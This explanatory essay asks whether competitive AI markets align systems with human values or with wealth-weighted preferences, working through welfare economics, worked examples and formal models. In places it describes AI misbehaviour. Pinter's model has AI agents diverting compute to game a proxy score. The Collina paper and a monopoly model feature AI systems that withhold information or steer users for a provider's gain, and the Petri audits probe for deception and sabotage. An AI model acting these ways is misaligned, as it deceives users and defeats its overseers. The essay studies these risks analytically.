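# Do competitive markets align AI systems with human values or with wealth-weighted preferences?

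## The claim that markets will align AI, and the terms needed to judge it

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue the goals people want it to. Most of this work is done by *providers*, the companies that train or sell AI systems. A handful train the large models behind chatbots, coding agents and office assistants, and many more sell products that run on those models. Some economists and AI commentators expect competition for customers to do much of the work of alignment, since a provider whose system behaves badly should lose business to one whose system behaves well. The usual objection is that sales measure how much people spend. If a rich buyer's wishes influence a company more than a poor buyer's do, competition aligns AI systems with *wealth-weighted preferences*, a total in which richer people's preferences count for more and those of people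 who buy nothing may not count at all.

### The case for the market

Commentators who put more weight on markets disagree with much writing on AI risk, which imagines one team building the first machine with general intelligence and giving it the team's own values. They think AI systems become more general bit by bit, so no system is "the first" in a sense that matters, and every new model is a product with a price and rivals. Companies mostly cater to their customers, and those that don't usually lose out to companies that do. Law and regulation constrain them as well. These pressures already shape commercial chatbots, and the commentators see no strong reason why they should stop once the systems get more capable. They conclude that developers' personal values will matter fairly little, and that anyone who wants to influence AI should worry less about the character of a particular chief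 executive and more about market structure and law.

The same proponents have some reservations. Training and running large models gets cheaper per user with scale, so the industry may shrink to a few firms that competitors can't displace. A government could take over AI development and run it as a monopoly. And developers may grow so rich from the technology that they gain outsized social and political power, whatever their customers think. Proponents treat these as reasons to care somewhat about developers' motives, but they still predict that markets will align AI. The point about rich developers is a bigger problem for them than it seems, because it concedes that great wealth brings more influence.

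By 2025, proponents had some evidence that the AI market was not becoming concentrated. In August of that year David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that fears of a single dominant model had turned out wrong. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, reproduces his reasons, which were that the leading models had similar test scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. Sacks counted five major American companies in vigorous competition, which in his view "brings out the best in everyone", but Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes his caveat that this could change. This evidence concerns the number of sellers and doesn't show whom they serve.

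In its policy version, the claim is that customers hold AI companies to account better than regulators do. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency without regulatory powers, asked the public how to make AI accountable. Chilson and Rinehart (2023), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, replied for the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, that the agency had overlooked the main mechanism, which is that dissatisfied customers leave. They argue that people go elsewhere when a product costs more than it is worth to them, that bad experiences damage a firm's reputation, and that firms publish audits and seek certificates because buyers like them. As a backstop, they point to laws that already apply to AI, such as those on discrimination, product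 liability and deceptive business practices. The result, they write, is products "benefiting individuals and thus in aggregate benefiting society as a whole".

Proponents also argue that regulation can weaken market discipline. Compliance costs fall hardest on small entrants, staff attend to checklists instead of users, and incumbents may capture regulators. Proponents conclude that a government should first identify a specific market failure, then show that its remedy would improve on the market enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

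Chilson and Rinehart concede two kinds of failure that matter for AI. Buyers may be unable to judge a complicated product, and an AI system's decisions may affect people other than its users, who then have no way to give the company feedback. They call such cases "always the exception, not the general rule", but they base this on general regulatory guidance and offer no evidence about how often AI products affect outsiders. An example from their own side suggests this may happen often. In a short version of the argument for Fox News, the Center pointed to a certification scheme for AI recruiting tools as a case of the market policing itself. But employers buy these tools and decide whether a certificate is worth having, and the applicants whom the tools reject are not customers. The NTIA called for audits of high-risk AI systems in March 2024, as Axios (2024) reported.

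Rinehart (2026) has since made the bolder argument, in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, that the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that holds long, realistic conversations with a model to try to elicit deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse, while another model scores the result. Anthropic's models scored as substantially less misaligned over 2025, and he reports significant progress at Google and OpenAI too. He calls xAI "a different story altogether" and warns that nothing guarantees the trend will continue at the next level of capability.

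This is evidence against the assumption that competition always erodes safety. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement, since xAI faced the same competition. Petri also tests for conduct that almost any customer would dislike, so its results offer little guidance on what a model should do when customers want different things, or when a customer wants something that hurts a stranger. Some experts doubt that commercial pressure is enough to secure even basic safety. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports AI professor Stuart Russell's view that safe systems are possible but will not arrive without regulation, because companies would have to make them "millions of times safer" to match the risk that society tolerates from, say, nuclear reactors.

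### Four claims in one

Getting from "AI companies compete" to "AI systems reflect human values" takes four steps, and each could fail while the others hold:

1. **Firms follow demand.** Providers build what buyers want, and those that refuse lose out.
2. **Demand counts people fairly.** What buyers as a group will pay for is a reasonable total of what people want.
3. **Demand shows what people value.** A purchase, a click or a renewed subscription is good evidence of what matters to the person who made it.
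4. **Demand covers everyone affected.** The people whom an AI system helps or harms are, near enough, the people who pay for it.

The prediction about who will shape AI depends only on firms following demand. Some people who make it are unsentimental about the outcome. They argue that a person who hires a worker wants the worker to serve them, not humanity at large, and that people will choose AI the same way, so the AI that sells will serve ordinary, mostly self-interested wants. Someone can accept this argument and still think the result falls well short of what "human values" suggests.

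The first step rests on what economists call *consumer sovereignty*, the idea that buyers' choices do, or should, decide what firms produce. These are separate claims, and economists have long argued over both. If subscribers abandon a chatbot because it lectures them, and the provider trains the next version to lecture less, the subscribers have exercised consumer sovereignty. The outcome also depends on who the buyer is. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant for doctors. It might free a doctor to spend longer with each patient, or the managers of the practice might give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The same software could lead to either outcome, and market incentives determine which one happens. If the managers buy the software, a provider that follows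 demand will follow the managers' preferences.

Whether demand represents people fairly depends on what one thinks of the *dollar vote*, a dollar of spending seen as a vote for what firms should produce. A student who pays $20 a month for an AI assistant casts twenty such votes, and a bank that spends $200,000 a month with the same provider casts ten thousand times as many. How people cast these votes depends on their *willingness to pay*, the most money they would give up to get something. Suppose one patient would pay up to $500 for an AI second opinion on a scan and another would pay up to $20. The first may be more worried or may just have more money, and a provider can't tell which from the two figures. Chilson and Rinehart measure markets against Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. That standard applies regardless of how people came to have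 the money they vote with.

The step from demand to values relies on *revealed preference*, a preference that an observer infers from a person's choices. An *endorsed preference* is one that the person still accepts after informed reflection. A man who talks to a companion chatbot until two every morning reveals a preference for doing so, but he does not endorse it if he wishes each day that he had slept. AI researchers, much like economists, use preferences as a stand-in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with values, found that most rely heavily on preferences and never define values.

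Finally, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. The rejected job applicant above bears such a cost if the recruiting tool discriminates unfairly. A tool that speeds up scientific discovery has positive externalities when its benefits to society far exceed what its developer earns.

### Direct and social alignment

"Alignment" can mean pleasing a customer or serving everyone concerned. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes the two. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever this does to others, and *social alignment* if it pursues goals that take into account everyone it affects.

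Two invented developers illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a system to screen résumés. To prevent racial bias, he removes race from the training data, but the system picks up on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race and reproduces the bias in past hiring. Direct alignment has failed because the system does not do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise user engagement on a social network. It does so, and political polarisation rises sharply. Mark finds out and changes nothing. His system does what he asked but harms society, which is a failure of social alignment.

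Korinek and Balwit then change one detail of Mark's case, so that the polarisation dismays him. The same model with the same effects is now a failure of direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. The two versions differ only in what the operator cares about, so better engineering can help Ted and the dismayed Mark, but not the public when Mark does not care about the polarisation. For that case, Korinek and Balwit look to social norms, laws, taxes on harmful uses, and rules that bind AI systems themselves. They accept some externalities. An AI system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having, provided that somebody has weighed the losses.

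Researchers tend to use "alignment" to mean the direct kind of alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, that an AI's goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intend, and notes that not all definitions in use are compatible. By that definition, an AI that runs a firm and ruthlessly maximises shareholder profit could be perfectly aligned. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) uses nearly the same example to show how a system can be faithful to its operator but at odds with wider society.

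Competition plausibly rewards direct alignment, since few people will pay for an assistant that ignores them, but even here market discipline has limits. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values the firm's profit, but it also values a "proxy score", such as passing a test without solving the problem, and it can divert capacity to raise that score. When agents divert more, less useful AI work gets done, firms want fewer workers, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin. Since the agents also value profit, this price change gives them a reason to divert less, without anyone planning it.

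In the model, diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm at once. That loss would cut profits but not proxy scores, so as it becomes more likely, the agents have less reason to do useful work and divert more. Each investor in AI capacity takes the risk as given and ignores their own small contribution to it, which is an externality as defined above. How much this matters in practice is unclear. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers imply little diversion for now.

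### Why "human values" is not one list

A provider that sincerely wanted social alignment would still need to know what to aim at. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that intentions, desires and values are different targets, and that even a clearly stated intention can be faulty. People also disagree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that once an AI system's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it becomes a problem of social choice, in which divergent preferences must be combined into one policy. Standard training on human ratings largely leaves this problem unaddressed.

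Majority voting does not always produce a consistent group ranking, as Condorcet noticed in 1785. Say three people must agree on how a chatbot responds to questions about drug doses. Ann prefers a full answer, then an answer with warnings, then a referral to a doctor. Ben prefers the warnings, then the referral, then the full answer. Carl prefers the referral, then the full answer, then the warnings. Two of the three prefer the full answer to the warnings, two prefer the warnings to the referral, and two prefer the referral to the full answer, so the group's ranking is circular. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no general method of turning individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking can meet a few modest conditions unless it lets one person dictate the result.

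Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker requirement, that a socially aligned system must at least respect the rankings on which a society broadly agrees. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that saving lives is good and that AI systems should not actively discriminate against minorities. Where people disagree, a society may decide to leave operators free to choose, or it may need politics to resolve the conflict. This seems sensible, but it leaves open many of the choices a provider has to make, each of which involves weighing some people's wishes against others'. A market weights those wishes by how much people pay. If Ben runs a hospital chain and is the only one of the three who pays, the chatbot will probably come with warnings.

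## Whose preferences a competitive market serves: a worked example

Economists can say exactly how much more Ben's wishes count than Ann's, at least in an idealised market. Such a market maximises a weighted sum of everybody's well-being, and the weights usually rise with wealth. The theory behind this result also provides the best formal argument for markets.

### The welfare theorems

The two welfare theorems of economics connect competition with Pareto efficiency. Both assume complete markets, where everything people care about has a price, and perfect competition, where every buyer and seller is too small to influence prices. In equilibrium, supply equals demand, each person buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, and each firm maximises its profit.

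Every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient by the first theorem, which further assumes only that some small change would always make each person better off. To see why, suppose another arrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than her budget, or she would have bought it already. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least what they spend now, or they could have bought it and had money left for something better. The new arrangement therefore costs more than everyone's total income. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at these prices, and incomes add up to the value of what the economy has, so it can't supply the new arrangement.

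The proof holds for any distribution of wealth. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. This is Pareto efficient if no slave could gain without someone else losing. Starvation can also be efficient, if relieving it would make some of the survivors worse off. Hammond adds that the theory equates a person's welfare with the preferences behind their purchases, which is an ethical judgement. Governments reject that judgement when they ban narcotics or make children go to school.

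Conversely, under the second theorem, a competitive market can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome if a government first redistributes wealth through lump-sum transfers, which are taxes and payments that don't depend on anything a person does. This theorem needs much stronger assumptions than the first. People must like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one, and production must have no economies of scale. Hammond also has to rule out some extreme concentrations of wealth.

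AI markets violate several of these conditions. A provider spends a large sum on training before it has any users, which creates economies of scale. A few large firms set their own prices. A job applicant whom a recruiting tool rejects has no market in which to pay for a fairer one. The theorems are still a useful benchmark because they describe a market working as well as it can, and even then they leave open who gets what.

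### The weights behind a market outcome

Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, showed that such a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's *welfare weight* is one divided by their *marginal utility of money*, the amount that one more dollar adds to their well-being. The marginal utility of money usually falls as people get richer, so richer people usually get larger weights. HET Website's *The Paretian System* traces the worry about equity that follows from falling marginal utility to Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians, who judged policies by total happiness.

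The derivation takes four steps:

1. Each person spreads their spending so that the last dollar adds the same utility wherever it goes. Write λ for a person's marginal utility of money. For every good the person buys, the utility of one more unit equals λ times the good's price.
2. Now imagine a planner who divides the same goods so as to maximise α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + …, where U is a person's utility and α is their welfare weight. At the best division, shifting a little of a good from one person to another can't raise the total. So α times the utility of one more unit must come to the same number for everyone who receives some of that good.
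3. In the market, by the first step, that product is α × λ × price. Everybody faces the same price, so the planner's condition holds if α × λ is the same for everybody. Setting each person's α to 1/λ achieves this.
4. Negishi assumes that utility is concave, which means roughly that extra units never add more than earlier ones did. Any division that meets the planner's condition is then a true maximum. Firms that maximise profit at market prices also choose the output the planner would want, so the market outcome is the planner's optimum with weights of 1/λ.

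Put less formally, a dollar's worth of benefit counts the same whoever receives it.

Negishi himself worked from the planner to the market, because he wanted to prove that an equilibrium exists. He started with arbitrary weights, found the planner's best division and the prices that go with it, and compared the cost of each person's bundle with their income. He then raised the weight of anyone whose bundle cost less than their income and lowered the weight of anyone whose bundle cost more. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights needs no adjustment. At those weights, each person's bundle costs exactly their income, so the planner's optimum is a market equilibrium.

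If utility is the logarithm of wealth, one more dollar adds 1/wealth to a person's utility, so their weight equals their wealth. Someone with $1,000 then counts twenty times as much as someone with $50. Similarly, Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, found that if buyers have fixed incomes and their utility doubles when they get twice as much of everything, the market maximises the sum of the logarithms of their utilities, each multiplied by that buyer's share of total income.

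The weights, including "twenty times as much", mean something only once we've decided how to compare Ann's utility with Ben's, and the market doesn't provide that comparison. Suppose we measure Ann's utility in units a tenth the size. All her utility numbers, including her marginal utility of money, become ten times larger and her weight falls to a tenth, but the market outcome stays the same. The logarithmic figures assume that everyone has the same utility curve. If an extra dollar instead added the same well-being to every life, the weights would be equal and the complaint about wealth would be much weaker. Few people believe that a dollar adds as much to a billionaire's well-being as to a cleaner's, but sales figures couldn't disprove it.

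The weights don't justify the outcome either. If utilities are concave and there are no economies of scale, every Pareto-efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, including the one where the dictator takes nearly everything. Negishi's result identifies the weights that correspond to a given distribution of wealth, but it doesn't show that anyone should accept them.

### One default for a hundred users

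A *shared model* is an AI system that behaves the same way for all its users. Suppose a provider must choose one default style for such a model, either A, which gives dense technical answers, or B, which explains things in plain steps. Ten users have $1,000 each, and each gains 2 units of well-being from A. Ninety users have $50 each, and each gains 3 units from B. Neither group gains from the other's default. An extra dollar adds 100/wealth units of well-being, which is the logarithmic case scaled by a constant.

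To a rich user, a dollar is worth 0.1 units, so the 2 units from A are worth about $20. To a poor user, a dollar is worth 2 units, so the 3 units from B are worth about $1.50, even though B does more for that user than A does for the rich one. Together, the ten rich users would pay about $200 for A and the ninety poor users about $135 for B, so a provider that wants revenue chooses A. The exact sums are about $2 lower, because each dollar a person gives up makes the next one more valuable to them.

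Negishi's weights produce the same totals. Each user's weight is one divided by their marginal utility of money, so the weight is 10 for a rich user and 0.5 for a poor one. The total is 200 for the ten rich users (10 × 2 units × 10) and 135 for the ninety poor users (90 × 3 units × 0.5).

Other ways of counting favour B. The last row of the table uses *equal budgets*, a market design in which every participant starts with the same purchasing power. Here, each of the hundred users gets $145, an equal share of the $14,500 they own in total.

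| Way of counting | Support for A | Support for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay, actual wealth | about $200 | about $135 | A |
| One vote each | 10 | 90 | B |
| Total utility | 20 units | 270 units | B |
| Willingness to pay, equal budgets | about $29 | about $386 | B |

An economist could still defend A on grounds of efficiency. If the provider were about to choose B, the ten rich users could offer each of the ninety poor users $1.60 to accept A instead. That would cost each rich user $14.40 for something worth nearly $20 and slightly more than compensate each poor user, so all hundred would be better off. This is a good argument for A with the payments, but a provider that picks A for its higher revenue has no reason to arrange them, and without them the ninety are worse off. Without payments, A and B are both Pareto efficient, because switching from either to the other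 hurts somebody.

The example so far makes voting look better than it is. Keep everybody at $145, and suppose that ten users would gain 40 units each from one default, perhaps because it works with the software they use to read the screen, while the other ninety would gain 1 unit each from a different default. The vote is again 90 to 10, and this time it overrides the people with much more at stake. Total utility favours the ten by 400 to 90. So does money, since the ten would pay about $478 and the ninety about $130. (The rising value of each remaining dollar matters more here. At a constant value per dollar, the ten would offer $580.)

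Willingness to pay has an advantage over a two-option ballot because it can register how much people care, but only if the people who care have money. If each of the ten had only $20 and the ninety shared the rest equally, the ten together could offer about $66 against the ninety's $142, and the provider would override them just as the voters did. With equal budgets, differences in spending reflect differences in how much people care much more closely.

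All these conclusions assume that the units of well-being are known. In practice, a provider sees payments and perhaps votes, but never the well-being figures of 2, 3 and 40 used in this example.

### When firms can sell both versions

A proponent of markets would object that the example forces everyone to share one default, when a provider could let users choose, just as shops sell both technical manuals and beginners' guides. The objection is often right. A setting for the tone of answers, for example, costs very little to add and can please both groups. Other differences between versions need their own data, testing and engineering, which somebody has to pay for.

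At the original wealth levels, A can bring in $200 and B $135 if firms can charge each user their full willingness to pay. If firms can also build both versions and serve extra users at no cost, the outcome depends on what each version costs to build. At $100 per version, firms build both, and the conflict disappears. At $150 per version, they build only A.

It would not be worthwhile for the ninety to fund B themselves. Splitting the $150 would cost each of them $1.67, a loss of about 3.3 units of well-being for a gain of 3. If the ten rich users paid instead, each would spend $15 and lose about 1.5 units. Together they would lose 15 units, and the ninety would gain 270. The market's failure to build B is therefore efficient given who has the money, and it looks bad only to someone who thinks everyone's units should count equally.

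Equal budgets would reverse the problem. B could then raise $386 and A only $29, so at either cost firms would build only B. The ten would get nothing because there are few of them.

Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, studied this disadvantage of small groups. Someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota, will find an Afghan restaurant only if enough other people in Fargo want one too, because some of a restaurant's costs stay the same however few diners it has. People with similar tastes therefore help one another by being numerous. Waldfogel argues that a market gives each person what they want only if firms can produce profitably at any scale, however small. Economists have usually made the claim without this condition when contrasting markets with majority rule.

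People with different tastes can also harm one another without meaning to. In one of Waldfogel's examples, a fruit seller needs ten customers to survive. Five people will buy only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so an apple seller can survive. Then five people arrive who will buy only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple seller with five. The apple seller closes, and the five people who buy only apples have nothing to buy. Waldfogel stresses that the group whose purchases drive out a product may be the smaller one.

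Waldfogel tested the idea on 246 American radio markets, where running a station costs the same however many people tune in. The number of stations aimed at black listeners, and the share of black people who listened, rose with the size of the local black population. A larger white population did not raise either figure and may have lowered them. He found similar patterns between Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners and between age groups. He also expected satellite and internet technology to help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours', because it gathers scattered customers into one large market. That should also help many small groups of AI users, since a provider can sell to them wherever they live. The benefit is smaller if a group's members are poor or if there are few of them even worldwide.

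Serving a small group costs more per person, so the group can get fewer products without being treated unfairly. To separate the effect of cost from unfair treatment, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, ask what welfare weights would lead a planner to choose the products the market offers. They illustrate this with a majority of 1,000 people and a minority of 500, each using only products made for it. The first product attracts a quarter of a group, the second another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Every product costs 100 to supply, customers pay 1 each, and products for the same group split the revenue equally.

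Firms keep entering as long as they can cover their costs, so the majority gets four products and the minority gets one. The fourth majority product adds only 31 customers, because most of its buyers come from the other three. A second minority product would cost the same and add about 62, but no firm supplies it, since two firms sharing 187 customers would both lose money. A planner who cared equally about both groups would replace the fourth majority product with a second minority one. Everybody in this example pays the same price, so the bias comes from group size, not wealth.

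By this method, white listeners to American radio in 2005 had two to three times the welfare weight of black listeners, and non-Hispanic listeners had one and a half to two times the weight of Hispanic listeners. Berry and colleagues attribute the gap to how such markets work, an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be hostile. Radio is an imperfect guide to AI subscriptions because advertisers, not listeners, pay for the stations. But the study shows that welfare weights can be estimated from real data and can be far from equal.

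### The marginal buyer

The example also assumed that firms collect everything each user would pay. Usually they set one price for many people, which weakens the link between value and revenue. Suppose that half of the ninety would pay $2 for B and the other half $1. B is still worth $135 to them in total. But a price of either $1 or $2 brings in only $90, so even at a fixed cost of $100 no firm builds it.

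A single price also affects how firms design a product. Spence, in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), argued that prices carry no information about how much quality is worth to buyers who would have bought the product anyway. Take an AI assistant with 100 subscribers. Twenty of them would pay at most $10 a month and eighty would pay up to $12. The provider charges $10, which earns $1,000, because a price of $12 would lose the twenty and earn only $960. Now consider two possible improvements:

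- One is worth 40 cents a month to each of the eighty keen subscribers and nothing to the others. Its total value is $32. The provider still can't charge more than $10 without losing the twenty, so it earns nothing from the improvement.
- The other is worth 40 cents to each of the twenty and nothing to the eighty. Its total value is $8. The provider can now charge everybody $10.40 and earn an extra $40.

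The provider makes the less valuable improvement because it responds to *marginal* buyers, those who would leave if the price rose. The people who rely on the product most have little influence over it. Weyl's *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* extends the point to platforms whose users benefit from one another's presence. A profit-maximising platform considers those benefits only to the extent that its marginal users value them. In both cases the distortion adds to the effect of wealth and would remain if everyone were equally rich.

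More competition need not remove it. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models a firm that pays once to develop its best version and can then copy or degrade it for free, as software companies do when they sell premium and basic editions. Ideally, everyone would get the best version, and the firm would improve it until the cost of further improvement equalled the average benefit across all buyers. A monopolist instead considers the benefit to the least keen buyer of the premium version, because that buyer limits what it can charge for an improvement. It therefore invests too little, and it may sell some people a degraded copy.

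Dall'Ara and Sartori then let several firms choose how good a product to develop before they compete on price. This competition drives the price of the second-best product to zero, and only the leader sells at a profit. As a result, more people get an undamaged product, but the best product is worse than a monopolist's would have been, because firms expect to earn less from developing it. The model fits AI loosely, since a chatbot uses costly computing power every time it answers. Still, its prediction of a free product just behind an expensive leader is familiar. Competition may therefore do more to give people access to existing quality than to make firms serve the average user.

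### Voting, buying and redistribution

The economist James Buchanan thought it misleading to treat a dollar spent as a vote. His essay *Individual Choice in Voting and the Market* (Buchanan 1954; French text, *Vote et marché*) lists six differences between voting and spending. Unequal power is only one of them, and the other five would remain if everyone had the same income.

Unlike a buyer, who knows what they will get, a voter can't be sure which option will win. Voters also know they are choosing for the whole group, so they may draw on their values rather than the tastes that guide their purchases. Buchanan's example is someone who votes for prohibition and still visits a bootlegger, without feeling any contradiction. Similarly, a person might pay for a chatbot that flatters them and vote for a rule against flattery. Voters share responsibility for the result and can abstain, whereas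 a buyer has to pay for their choice. Buchanan therefore doubts that a public-spirited vote always reflects higher motives, since the voter may not have considered what would have to be given up.

He also thinks markets offer finer choices and less coercion than voting. A shopper can divide their income among thousands of goods, whereas most ballots offer all-or-nothing choices. A dollar vote is also never overruled, because the buyer gets what they paid for, while an outvoted citizen has to live with a result they opposed.

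Buchanan makes an exception for production that firms can't divide into small amounts. A product disappears if too few people buy it, and its remaining customers may then look like voters who backed the loser. He resists the comparison because their earlier purchases did get them what they chose. A shared model is a harder case for him, because once the provider has chosen A, the ninety users who want B can either pay for a product that gives them nothing or go without. They are like an outvoted minority, although they make up nine-tenths of the users. Buchanan's case for the market is much stronger when users can choose their own version.

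On inequality, he distinguishes power from freedom. A poor buyer has less power than a rich one but is just as free from coercion. He argues that if a society can change how much power people bring to the market, voting loses its apparent advantage, and people can judge voting and markets on their other merits.

The standard economic reply to complaints about wealth-weighted preferences is to leave the market alone and redistribute money through taxes and transfers. In the first example, if each of the ten gave up a little over $130, or about 9 percent of all the money in total, to be shared among the ninety, each side would pay about $174 for its preferred default. With any larger transfer, the provider would choose B without anyone having to regulate the model's behaviour. Some proposals apply the same idea more narrowly and give people equal budgets only for decisions about AI.

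The reply is sound only within the limits of the second welfare theorem, on which it relies. Real governments mostly tax income and spending, which people can change in response, so redistribution causes efficiency losses that a lump-sum transfer would not. Hammond adds that even the right transfers may leave several possible equilibria, some of them much worse than the intended one. The theorem also excludes economies of scale, so transfers don't guarantee that the market will serve small groups, and they don't stop a provider from catering to its marginal buyers. AI companies also sell across borders, and no government can tax rich users in one country to support poor users in another.

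Buchanan acknowledges that in many real situations a society can't change the distribution of power separately. Where it can, he says, voters have to make the decision. This defense of the market therefore depends on an election to set the welfare weights first.

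## Competition among misaligned AI providers: a formal model and its tests

The provider in the hundred-user example wanted only revenue. Real providers may also want users to buy a sponsor's product or vote the way the founder votes, and they can steer users who know less than they do. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) present a mathematical model in which competition protects users from such providers, even if every provider is badly misaligned, as long as the providers are biased in different directions. Collina and colleagues posted the first version in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

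### The game

A user has to choose an action without knowing all the facts that determine how it will turn out. A doctor, for instance, may not know which of two drugs will suit a patient. Several AI systems know more than she does. The game then runs as follows:

1. Each provider commits to a *conversation rule*, which settles how its AI will reply at any point in any conversation. In practice, a provider does this when it trains a model and releases it.
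2. The user learns what the rules are like, from experience or reputation, and decides how to question the AIs.
3. She talks to them, updates her beliefs and takes the action with the highest expected utility.
4. Everyone receives a payoff that depends on her action and on the facts.

Providers care about what the user does, whether or not she used their AI to decide. A drug maker profits from a prescription even if the doctor consulted a rival's system. Collina and colleagues study the game's Nash equilibria, in which no provider can do better by changing only its own rule. They compare the user's result with what she would get from a single, perfectly aligned AI, whose provider wants exactly what she wants.

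### The market alignment condition

The main assumption is *approximate market alignment*. Write u(a, y) for the user's utility from action a when the facts are y, and U₁ to Uₖ for the utilities of the k providers. The condition holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant c, such that for every action and every set of facts

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

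In other words, some weighted average of the providers' utilities is within ε of the user's utility, after shifting by a constant. No single provider's utility has to be close to the user's, and nobody has to know the weights, because they are used only in the proof.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems that drug makers have built or sponsored. Each system favours good treatment, other things being equal, but also favours its maker's drug. Suppose company 1 makes drug X and company 2 makes drug Y. In invented numbers, the right drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.4. Each company gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 0.3 whenever she prescribes its own drug.

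| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Company 1 | Company 2 | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| X | Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Y | X | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Y | Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Company 1 prefers X even for patients who need Y, and company 2 prefers Y for every patient. Exactly one company gets the extra 0.3 whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the average of the two companies' figures is always the doctor's figure plus 0.15. The condition therefore holds exactly (ε = 0) with weights of one half and c = −0.15.

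The condition can also hold by chance. If every provider aims at the user's utility and misses at random, the errors tend to cancel out, but this may take a very large group of providers. For two drugs and two kinds of patient, the paper's formula requires 254 independent providers to get within 0.1 of the doctor's utility with 95 percent confidence. Fewer would often be enough, because the formula is conservative and allows only equal weights. But Sacks counted five major American companies, so the argument from opposed interests looks more promising than the argument from random error.

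### Why a provider that withholds information loses the user

Suppose half the patients need each drug, and neither AI gives the doctor useful information. If she prescribes X to everyone, she gets 0.5 on average, company 1 gets 0.8 and company 2 gets 0.5. If company 2's AI gave honest advice instead, the doctor would rely on it and prescribe the right drug every time, which would raise her payoff to 0.6 and company 2's to 0.75. Company 2 might be tempted to recommend Y to a few patients who need X, but then company 1 would gain by winning the doctor back with honest advice.

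The general proof uses the weighted average of the providers' payoffs, which rises and falls with the user's utility when the condition holds exactly. If the user is getting less utility than a perfectly aligned AI would give her, honest advice would raise that average, so at least one provider would gain from it. That provider would switch to honest advice, so the situation is not an equilibrium. If the condition holds only approximately, each side of the comparison can be off by ε, so the user's utility can fall short of the perfectly aligned level by at most 2ε.

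This argument needs the user to end up doing the same thing whichever provider gives her the honest advice. The paper's three main results secure this in different ways:

- **A user who consults every AI and reasons perfectly.** Suppose one perfectly aligned AI could lead her to the best action, given everything that she and the AIs know. Then in every equilibrium she does as well as she would with that AI, minus at most 2ε.
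- **A user who makes mistakes.** She reports her honest estimates in each round and picks better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best. She still comes close to the best possible result in every equilibrium, provided that her information and the AIs' are substitutes, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The guarantee gets weaker if conversations are short or her choices are erratic.
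- **A user who picks one provider.** After a trial period she uses only the AI that serves her best on average. In every equilibrium she does as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, minus at most 2ε, without any assumption about how her information relates to the AIs'.

The last result is the closest to how people and companies buy AI.

Several biased advisers are not enough to fully inform a decision-maker unless they respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's, so their biases cancel exactly. Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent"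 for every innocent defendant and for half the guilty ones, so the judge is just willing to acquit when she hears it. The judge averages 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.

A monopolist can do even less for the user. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a single misaligned AI as a complement to the competitive model. The user has to guess a series of yes-or-no facts, and the AI wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the AI plays its best strategy, she scores at most one and a half times what she would have scored without it. If the facts are independent, she gains nothing.

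### Testing the condition

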